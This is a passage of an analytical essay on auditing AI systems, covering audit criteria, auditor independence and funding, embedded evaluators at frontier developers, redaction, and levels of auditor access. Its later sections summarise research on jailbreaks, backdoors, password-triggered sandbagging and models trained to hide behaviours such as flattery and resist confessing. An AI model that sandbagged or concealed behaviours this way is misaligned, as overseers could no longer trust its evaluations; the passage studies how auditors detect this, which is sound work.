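- The purpose is to measure compliance with a stated law or standard.
- The auditors have standardised training and accreditation.
- At least part of the result is public.

The method copies the division of labour in financial audit, where a company prepares its accounts and an auditor gives an opinion on them. In the version that Lam and colleagues prefer, the company tests its own system and submits the evidence. The auditor reads it, asks for more where necessary, and checks that it is genuine, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a verdict on each criterion, an overall outcome and a formal opinion. The alternative is for the auditor to test the system directly. Lam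 and colleagues worry that auditors who do so are not independent enough to judge their own tests, although they concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Verifying the company's evidence is also more efficient. Lam and colleagues disclose that they all work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits.

Lam and colleagues derived 14 criteria for New York's hiring law. Eight are about comparing selection rates between groups, three about governance and three about risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the comparison, but they argue that nobody can rely on the numbers without knowing how the company arrived at them. In one of their examples, hiring software displays candidates page by page, and recruiters are much more likely to contact people on the first page. An auditor who learns this from the company's risk assessment can ask whether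 the selection rate counts everyone the software displays or only those on page one.

Some of the criteria are more precise than others. An auditor can fairly easily establish whether someone at the company is accountable for bias, and a sub-criterion adds that this person must have influence over product changes. But another criterion requires "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", which brings back the original problem. More seriously, none of the 14 criteria sets a minimum ratio. The CV vendor could apparently pass with a ratio of 0.70, as long as it calculated the figure properly, disclosed it, and had an accountable person and a decent risk assessment.

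Lam and colleagues attribute such limits to the law, which does not require a tool to pass its audit. They have a point, because an auditor can't invent a legal duty. But they added governance and risk criteria that the law does not mention, so the limits were partly their own choice. Financial auditors have less discretion, because accounting rules define how a company should count its revenue.

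### When the company writes its own criteria

An auditor can judge a frontier developer against the safety framework it publishes, which describes the dangers the developer tests for and what it will do about them. The White House accord of September 2026, under which the leading companies will hire auditors, seems to work similarly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the accord calls on developers to establish internal controls and bring in outsiders to assess whether those controls work. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour.

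The difference can come from the promises as well as the auditors. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until, in a specified test, its filters block 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Another promises "safeguards appropriate to the risk". Both release equally capable models with filters that block 95%. The first developer fails its audit and the second passes, although the danger is the same. After a few results like this, the first developer's lawyers will probably advise it to write like the second. Proposals to certify models against specific claims, which the Center for Democracy and Technology lists among recent policy ideas, have the same weakness if the developer picks the claims.

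There are still decent reasons to use these frameworks. The developer knows its own models best, many of the worst dangers have no agreed thresholds, and a company can revise a framework in weeks. Auditing against a framework is also a useful check on whether the company did what it promised, but it doesn't support the conclusion that the model is safe.

SOC 2 handles a similar problem somewhat better. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, has undergone a SOC 2 examination. According to METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), the organisation under examination selects the criteria that apply and states its own controls, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the design of those controls is suitable. The AICPA wrote the criteria that METR's controls had to meet. If a law or standard set criteria for safety frameworks, an auditor could likewise judge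 whether a framework's promises are good enough.

The easiest remedy is to publish both frameworks, so that anyone can see that one developer promised 99% while the other made no definite commitment. But companies may write more cautiously if they expect regulators and litigants to read them.

Legislators can also set minimum contents, as California did in SB 53, which requires companies to publish frameworks covering certain subjects. But a company can still write "appropriate" under every heading. A stricter rule would require each promise to state what it applies to, what evidence will be used to check it, and what counts as passing. The company would still choose the threshold, but it would have to publish a specific number.

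An open-ended risk audit covers dangers that the framework leaves out. Mökander and colleagues include such audits for the organisation and the model, and keep compliance audits for applications. *Addressing the regulatory gap* goes further, arguing that some external oversight should come from institutions that are not bound by fixed standards, because entrenched procedures can become formalities. A developer can dispute the findings of a risk audit more easily than a failed test. But if the auditor publishes those findings beside the compliance result, readers can see when a company has kept all its promises but made none about a danger such as theft of the model.

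### Whether to fix standards now

Many auditors would like firmer standards soon, and several of those interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* wanted regulators to do more to define best practice. Lam and colleagues add that without standard procedures, the quality of audits varies and auditors may be liable for false assurance. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), which reviews audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, found that these audits did not systematically follow a standard and looked more like evaluations. But over 66% of them were only concepts or proposals, so the finding partly reflects how new this work is.

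The main argument for waiting is that, as Brundage and colleagues observe, traditional standards change over years while AI capabilities change within months. For example, the AICPA published its draft revision of SOC 2 in October 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies could adopt them earlier. Methods of manipulating prompts will probably have changed a good deal by the end of 2027.

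Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing more standards now is harmful because it produces inconsistent documents that companies ignore. They propose an AI Audit Standards Board to develop auditing methods and keep updating them, drawing on how aviation, nuclear power and accounting set their rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar institution, modelled on the US regulator that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would set baseline standards for frontier auditors and track how the market develops. In the meantime, they expect customers, investors and insurers to press companies to follow voluntary standards.

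A board could revise a test without waiting for new legislation. It would still have to choose between incompatible definitions of fairness, and companies would have the expertise and the motive to influence it. Lam and colleagues raise this concern, corporate capture, about audit standards in general. A board would need members who can speak for the people an AI system affects, and enough technical staff of its own to question what companies tell it.

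AI companies make a related complaint that, under US state laws, each state may demand a different audit of the same model. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Duplicate audits do add costs, and inconsistent criteria make results harder to compare. But exempting companies from state rules before a national standard exists would only reduce the requirements they must meet, without creating the standard-setting body that Manheim and colleagues want.

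States could reduce the duplication without adopting identical rules. Ema and colleagues favour interoperability, in which jurisdictions agree on terms and basic concepts but keep their separate frameworks. Two states might accept the same test results for a model but apply different thresholds to them. Most of the expense probably comes from gathering the evidence, so applying a second threshold would add little to it.

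Regulators could also settle the form of the criteria well before the thresholds. Every criterion would name an object, evidence and a condition from the start, and a board would revise the tests and thresholds on a published schedule. AIUC recommends that assessment records state which version of the criteria the assessor used. A buyer could then see that a model had passed the 2026 filter test and would not assume that it could pass the 2028 test.

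## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

Once the criterion for the CV tool is precise, two auditors who read the same logs should reach the same verdict. But an auditor may still not report that verdict, because the vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it the next year.

Mökander and colleagues accept that an audit is only as good as the institution behind it. They list five arrangements for carrying out audits, each of which has a precedent in another field.

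| Auditor | Who pays | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Private firm | The auditee, which also chooses the firm | Accounting firms that audit company finances |
| Government agency | Government, industry or both | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines |
| Industry body | Member companies, through fees | The British Safety Council, for workplace safety |
| Non-profit | Public grants and donations | The Rainforest Alliance, for forestry |
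| International organisation | Member countries | The International Atomic Energy Agency, for nuclear medicine |

They discuss the trade-offs only for private firms and a government agency. Private firms are under constant pressure to innovate, which helps when the models change every few months, but they need good relations with developers to stay in business and so may collude with them. A government agency would be more independent and would treat companies more uniformly, but it could take longer to reach a decision and might hold back useful products.

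A single company would find it hard to get rid of an industry body, since all the members pay for it, but the members share an interest in easy rules. A non-profit can do without the auditee's money, but it still needs access, which a developer can withdraw. All types of auditor have trouble finding experts, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Private firms can probably match those companies' salaries more easily than a government agency or a non-profit.

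A competent auditor may still lack legitimacy in other countries. The FDA has a solid international reputation, but as Mökander and colleagues point out, some countries would not accept the judgement of another country's agency. An international organisation would be more widely accepted but slower to set up, which matters because AI changes a great deal in a few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

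A regime can use several of these arrangements at once. For example, Mökander and colleagues suggest that the bodies that already test and certify medical devices before they reach the market could also audit medical products built on language models. The developer of the underlying model could have a different auditor.

### Which audits suit a public body

Stein and colleagues looked for a more systematic way to divide the work by studying nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, including those for aircraft, medical software, radio devices and the annual reports of listed companies. They split each audit into three steps: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

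Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves when the information was sensitive, checking the company's claims was expensive, the risks were uncertain, and failure could seriously harm outsiders. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. Frontier AI meets most of these conditions. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that require access to a model's internals. They think private auditors under public oversight could more efficiently handle governance audits, security audits, and tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

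A government agency is the natural choice to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the test questions are themselves dangerous and judging the answers may require classified knowledge. A consultancy could check whether the model's developer followed its release procedure. The same reasoning would probably favour private auditors for products such as the CV tool, because there are many vendors and an auditor can check selection rates cheaply.

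The study describes how governments have divided the work in other industries, but does not measure which division works best. A public body can also be officially responsible for work that it largely delegates. The US aviation regulator allowed Boeing's own employees to do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A public body needs enough skilled staff to do its share of the work. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that AI auditing could require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States.

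### When the auditee chooses and pays

Private firms already do much of this work, and their fees can distort their audits. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of £50,000 a year from the CV vendor and expects to keep the contract for four more years if the tool passes. Failing the tool puts £200,000 of profit at risk. Suppose also that a false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered, which would cost the firm £2 million in lost business. The expected cost of a false pass is 0.05 × £2 million, or £100,000, which is less than the £200,000 the firm risks losing by reporting honestly.

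There are two ways to change this. One is to re-check enough audits to raise the chance of discovery to 15%, which would bring the expected cost of a false pass to £300,000 and make honesty more profitable. The other is to give the vendor no say in who audits it next year, so that the firm has no future fees to protect. The EU's rules for auditors of large online platforms ban fees that depend on the result, but such a ban does neither, because a firm on a fixed fee can still hope for another contract.

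Few auditors would do this calculation consciously. They are more likely to give a good client the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is ambiguous.

The vendor can also get a lenient audit without anyone breaking the rules. Suppose three honest firms use slightly different methods. One would count every applicant, another would leave out applicants who did not state their sex, and the third would combine small job categories, and the gaps would mostly cancel out. The vendor asks about their methods before signing a contract and hires the third. Each firm would have reported what it found, but if other vendors choose auditors this way, published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Firms that refuse a client's conditions, as Rumman Chowdhury did, lose the work.

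### The experiment in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from environmental auditing in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised experiment covering 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the experiment changed several things together:

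- Plants received an auditor at random and could not choose their own.
- The auditors' fees came from a central pool and were fixed in advance.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, an implausible number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the smoke), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not.

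The plants responded by polluting less, even though the legal limits had not changed. Emissions fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions vary between plants). This effect was modest, but the reductions were largest among the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate reports.

Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment and the repeat measurements might each have achieved little without the other. Someone who copies only the central pool can't assume that it will produce the same improvement.

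An AI auditor who depends on the auditee for future work has the same reason to be lenient. The remedy carries over best to products like the CV tool, because there are enough vendors and potential auditors to make random assignment feasible, and a second team can recalculate interview rates from the same logs.

The Gujarat design is harder to apply to frontier developers. A second engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again the next day, but no comparable measurement shows whether a developer's safeguards are "appropriate to the risk", and two competent auditors could honestly disagree. Only a handful of frontier developers exist, and not many more organisations are able to audit them, so a random draw might include just two or three candidates. The regulator in Gujarat could also penalise plants on the basis of the reports, whereas a voluntary AI audit may not go to anyone with the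 power to act on it. The fall in pollution is therefore weaker evidence about AI audits than the fall in false reports.

A central fund would be easier to adapt. Each developer could pay in a levy proportional to its revenue, and a public body could use the money to appoint auditors. Stein and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a pool of firms would receive appointments according to their expertise and a mix of public money and industry fees would pay for the work.

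The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a policy framework in which Anthropic, itself a leading frontier developer, calls for developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluator. But a fee is a financial tie, so either someone else would have to pay the evaluator or the rule would need an exception for the fee.

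### Auditors whom nobody hired

Even a good system for appointing auditors does not cover people who audit a company without its consent. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) uses "third-party" only for auditors who have no contract with the company, and calls hired outsiders "second-party". By this definition, ORCAA's work for HireVue was a second-party audit, although most companies and legislators would call it third-party. The distinction is useful because an auditor with no contract has no fee to lose, but usually has no right to inspect the company's systems or records.

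"Who Audits the Auditors?" was the first broad survey of people who audit AI systems. It catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations, and drew on a survey of 152 practitioners and interviews with 10 leaders in the field. It concluded that, without common standards, outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim that its system has been audited, and that such claims may make harm worse. Its recommendations include compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, standard ways to report harm, and a direct role for the people a system is most likely to harm. It also recommends some formal evaluation of auditors and "potentially" accreditation.

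The caution about accreditation is understandable, because allowing only accredited firms to audit could shut out academics, journalists and campaigners. Raji and Buolamwini themselves audited Amazon's Rekognition without asking the company, and these groups do similar work. A sensible compromise would be to require accreditation for audits that satisfy a legal duty and let anyone publish other kinds.

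In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable. To support independent outside auditors, they propose a national incident reporting system, which would help show where audits are most needed, and an oversight board that would vet auditors and help them get access. They also want rules about what happens after an audit, such as publication of the results, so that a company cannot quietly ignore bad findings.

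In the CV case, rejected applicants might report that the tool seems to penalise people who learned English as adults. Under the proposal, a cluster of such reports could prompt an audit, and the board could help a university team obtain the scoring logs. The vendor would not choose the team or the question it investigates.

Outsiders also need legal protection because companies can retaliate. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform, saying they had collected data without permission. But someone has to decide which outsiders deserve protection, and a company will reasonably object if anyone who claims to be an auditor can demand its users' data. This is one reason Raji and colleagues want a board to vet outside auditors.

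### Supervising the auditors

Accreditation is the usual way to check that an auditor is competent and impartial. For management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, a national accreditation body reviews each certification body's procedures and staff qualifications, watches some of its audits, and can withdraw its accreditation.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025, the companion standard for certification bodies, adds AI-specific requirements to an older general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The older standard requires certifiers to manage threats to their impartiality and bars them from selling advice on building a system they will later certify. The newer one covers matters such as auditors' knowledge of AI and how much time they need for an audit. Without it, a firm that has long certified factories could send a quality-control expert who knows nothing about language models.

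Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 should improve auditors' competence more than their independence. The vendor still chooses and pays its certification body, and can move to another accredited one if it dislikes the first. The standard also applies only to audits of management systems, so an accredited certifier may not be good at testing a model for dangerous capabilities. A public register of auditors, which California has taken up as an idea, or independence rules like those in Illinois's law on frontier developers could cover more types of audit.

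Financial auditing offers a stronger model, in which a supervisor inspects the auditors' work. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. Firms that audit listed companies must register with the board, which sets auditing standards, inspects a selection of past audits and can fine or bar auditors. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. The law allows only two of its five members to be accountants, which limits the profession's control over it. Fees on listed companies provide most of its funding.

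An oversight board for AI auditors, such as those proposed by Raji and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues, could select ten audits of hiring tools each year, obtain the logs and repeat the calculations. For audits of frontier developers, it could check whether the auditor had read the documents cited in its report and followed up on worrying answers in interviews. Even when there is no single right answer, an inspector can tell whether an auditor had reasonable grounds for a conclusion.

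The American board makes bad audits more likely to be discovered, as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat, but it still lets the company choose its auditor. The same law tries to limit the harm from this by giving the choice to a committee of the company's independent directors, banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their clients, and requiring lead partners to rotate. An AI regime could address both problems by inspecting audits and appointing auditors centrally.

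Inspections work only if auditors do not know in advance which audits the inspectors will review. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after people at the firm obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and used them to improve the paperwork for those audits. Some of these people had previously worked for the board. The risk of leaks would be at least as great in AI, where a supervisor would have to recruit from a very small group of specialists, many of whom would have worked for the auditors or developers and might well want to return.

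### Putting evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different arrangement for frontier developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and that outsiders should be able to verify that they do. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared this arrangement to bank supervision, in which government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, and committed Anthropic to it immediately.

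Within a week, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consultancy, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR, the non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

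One good reason to have evaluators work inside an AI company all year is that they might see a manager overrule a safety team, and can ask the people involved why it happened. An evaluator who only tests a finished model for two weeks will not see decisions made at other times.

Embedded evaluators may come to see things as the company does. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to go to staff drinks on Fridays and to find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of technology law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Even an honest evaluator could easily assume, after six months of lunches with the safety team, that a missing record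 was an oversight.

METR already has some of these ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers "No" and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The essay also objects that METR accepts free use of AI models from developers although it refuses their money, and that about 35 employees can't monitor a company with thousands. Some of the essay's accusations about motives go well beyond the evidence, but its criticism of the comparison with bank supervisors is fair, because a bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

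METR has not always wanted the role of auditor. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement, the organisation had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Anthropic lists independence among the things evaluators need, which rules out holding equity in the company they evaluate. A rule against holding shares is easy to enforce, but it does little about friendships between evaluators and company staff. Rotating the evaluators every year or two would help, but they would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

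The shortage of qualified people makes rotation harder. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match each role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Six people can't do this at a large developer. The money from Anthropic and Accenture may increase the supply of auditors, but it could also create a profession whose largest customer is the company it examines. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

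The more basic objection is that the company still sets the terms of its own supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow down. A law could meet part of this objection by preventing the company from sending the evaluators away. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Such a law would bring the arrangement closer to bank supervision, especially if a public body chose the evaluators.

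### Who decides what the evaluators may publish

Amodei's original proposal gave the evaluators the right to publish their findings and Anthropic the right to redact them. According to Krywko, the company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, whatever the stated rule. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

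The first results suggest that the limit on redaction has some value. In November METR published two documents based on its access to Anthropic. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), partly disagreed with the company. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This conclusion appeared even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review.

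METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, and it is in a sense a safety reason. But the redactions also show how much a company can withhold without breaking its promise about unfavourable findings, since the best evidence about a frontier developer's research is nearly always proprietary.

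METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. This protection is valuable because readers at least know that they are relying on METR's judgement, but they can't check that judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant's opinion is useful without the underlying receipts because other accountants would treat the receipts in much the same way. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

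Publishing everything would expose real secrets, some of which could help people build dangerous systems. It would be better to let a public body with its own experts read the full report and rule on disputed redactions. That body could also occasionally give the unredacted evidence to a second evaluator and compare the conclusions. This is about as close as a frontier audit can come to the way a pollution audit is checked, by measuring the smoke again.

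## Deciding what the auditor may see

An independent auditor can still miss a serious fault if the auditee shows too little. Suppose the auditor of the CV tool may only submit CVs and read the scores. The auditor could send pairs of invented CVs that differ only in a year of parental leave and discover that the leave lowers an applicant's score by 12 points. But the auditor would not see the instruction about "continuous experience" that causes the drop, and so could not tell the vendor what to change.

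### Kinds of access

| Access | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | How does the system respond to the inputs the auditor thought of trying? |
| Probabilities and reasoning text | How close did the model come to a different answer, and what did it write before answering? |
| Weights and activations | Does the model internally register something it never mentions, such as an applicant's sex? |
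| The right to fine-tune | What can the model do after a little extra training? |
| Training data | Did the model learn from biased, illegal or dangerous material? |
| Documents | What did the company know, and what did it decide? |
| Logs | What has the system done to real people? |
| Staff | Do people follow the documented procedures? |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and activations are the values it computes while processing an input. Probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. If the model gives a harmful one-word answer a probability of 4%, that answer will appear about once in 25 attempts, so an auditor who can see the probability needs far fewer queries to find it than one who sees only the model's answers.

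Auditors usually call access to outputs "black-box", access to some internals "grey-box" and access to all internals "white-box", but they disagree about the boundaries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts fine-tuning as white-box and puts documents, code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. Mökander and colleagues include access to the company's staff and buildings in white-box access. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw instead of giving only a label.

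### Seven levels and three layers

Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, replace the colours with seven levels:

1. **Process access:** the auditor cannot query the model and relies on checklists and information about its development.
2. **Model access:** the auditor queries the model with invented inputs.
3. **Input access:** the auditor runs the model on the data the company used to train and check it, and can compare selection rates.
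4. **Outcome access:** the auditor also sees the true outcomes, and can check how often the model rejects people who were qualified.
5. **Parameter control:** the auditor can adjust the model's parameters to see how stable its results are.
6. **Learning goal:** the auditor also knows what the training rewarded, and can retrain the model to measure how much accuracy a fairer version would lose.
7. **White-box:** the auditor knows everything the developer knows, including the model's design.

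At each higher level, the auditor can give more detailed feedback and the company can conceal less. Koshiyama and colleagues think level 7 suits internal auditors best, because it requires so many agreements about confidentiality and data.

Mökander and colleagues, who worked from an earlier version of this typology, want external governance auditors to have the highest level of access. Those auditors should also examine safeguards on risky projects that a developer would rather not discuss in public. Model auditors need a middle level, which lets them manipulate the model's parameters and review how it was trained, but not see how the company is run. For application audits, black-box access, the input data or even public information is often enough.

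These recommendations are hard to place on a single scale. A governance auditor who wants to know who can stop a release needs meeting minutes and interviews, and has little use for the model's activations. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by separately rating access to the model, information about it, and time. Time is easy to overlook, but an auditor with one week could not make much use of a thousand pages of internal test results. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

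It is also doubtful that low-level access is enough for application audits where the stakes are high. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* recommends high-level access for high-risk systems and gives recruitment as an example. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell could not establish the cause of the shortlisting gap from a large set of records. The auditor of the CV tool should at least see the vendor's instructions and logs. The vendor cannot provide the model's weights because it only rents the model from the developer.

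### The case against black-box audits

As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading models had worked almost entirely from outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough, for five reasons:

- Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they tend to miss jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).
- They cannot examine the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal could come from the model or from a filter in front of it.
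- The results depend on which questions the auditor chose, and a developer that knows the questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying fault.
- Explanations are unreliable, because a language model's account of its reasons often does not match how it reached the answer.
- An auditor who finds a fault learns little about how to repair it.

An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model hardest towards a harmful answer. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by doing this on an openly available model and then trying the results on the closed ones. Access to internals could also help show that a fault is absent. A black-box auditor who wants to show that a model does not pander to users' politics can only collect examples of even-handed answers. Activations that did not distinguish conservative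 users from liberal ones at all would be stronger evidence.

Casper and colleagues make a similar case for giving auditors information from outside the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked, and they could hardly have confirmed it was there from a model's answers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access carries fewer risks than deeper access, auditors can easily repeat the queries, and the answers show how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues say, since the minimum may not be enough. It is harder to say when an auditor needs more, and in 2024 there was little direct evidence. Casper and colleagues had surveyed what each technique can do, but had not compared auditors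 with and without deeper access.

### How much deeper access has helped

Researchers have since made such comparisons with auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which models conceal their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password.

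The auditors first had 160 person-hours to query the models and use probes, which are simple detectors that read activations. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. The probes pointed to a sandbagger that the black-box methods missed, but they also raised false alarms, partly because the other team had taught some models odd habits such as double negatives. The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 worked examples. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, when guessing would have got two or three right.

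Fine-tuning was more useful than this score suggests. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may only need to measure its best performance. The game involved only one team of auditors and a handful of models. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model trained to sandbag with a password may be easier to restore than one that sandbags without being deliberately trained to.

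The results for other internal access are less encouraging. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The auditor was an AI agent that could make ten guesses about each model. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with its best tool, which was black-box. This tool used a second AI model to write many passages of plain text, which the model under test then continued outside the usual chat format, where it revealed more.

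White-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the models most strongly trained not to confess. One tool that altered activations to make models more honest cut overall success to 22.3%, because the models confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

This counts against the idea that seeing more of a model always helps auditors find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, and a more skilled investigator might have made better use of the model's internals. Their best tools also needed privileges that an ordinary chat window does not offer. Both experiments used versions of the same open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and newer models or better tools could give different results. For now, an auditor who can't get full access should probably ask for generous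 querying rights and fine-tuning before activations.

### Meeting the auditee's objections

Companies have good reasons to refuse access. Charnock and colleagues note that probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, that evaluators may carry know-how from one developer to another, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version without safety training to plan a cyberattack. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. A thief who obtained the weights would have the whole model. The CV vendor might worry most about exposing applicants' personal data.

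Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may also limit access because auditors might find poor performance or careless risk management. They point out that auditors may leak less information than employees, since developers regularly recruit one another's researchers.

Most of the legitimate worries can be reduced, but each arrangement makes the audit less reliable in some way.

| Arrangement | How it works | Cost in reliability |
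|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Auditors work in a secure room at the company | Fewer people see the evidence, and the company can watch what they look for |
| Remote environment | Auditors' programs run on the company's servers, and the weights stay there | Auditors can run only the tests that the system permits |
| Stand-in model | Auditors write tests on a mock version, and the company runs them on the real one | Auditors cannot easily follow up a surprising result |
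| Split team | A few auditors see the most sensitive material under a strict agreement | Their colleagues cannot check how they read it |
| AI-made summary | Software condenses material that the company won't share | Auditors may not notice an omission |
| Confidentiality terms | A contract limits what auditors may disclose | Readers must trust the auditor's judgement |

On-site review has a long history in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. A remote environment is cheaper and could in principle permit almost any white-box test. However, test results can sometimes reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over specific requests. The auditor also needs proof that the model on the server is the one customers use.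 Secure enclaves, which are isolated computing environments, could protect both sides' secrets, but Charnock and colleagues report that all the parties still have to be online at the same time.

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors deeper access when the audit promises more assurance, and their suggestions include split teams and AI-made summaries. A split team seems clearly better than a summary, because a person who has read the original can answer a colleague's questions about it. The company's word is an even weaker substitute for seeing the original. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and METR's readers had to take this on trust.

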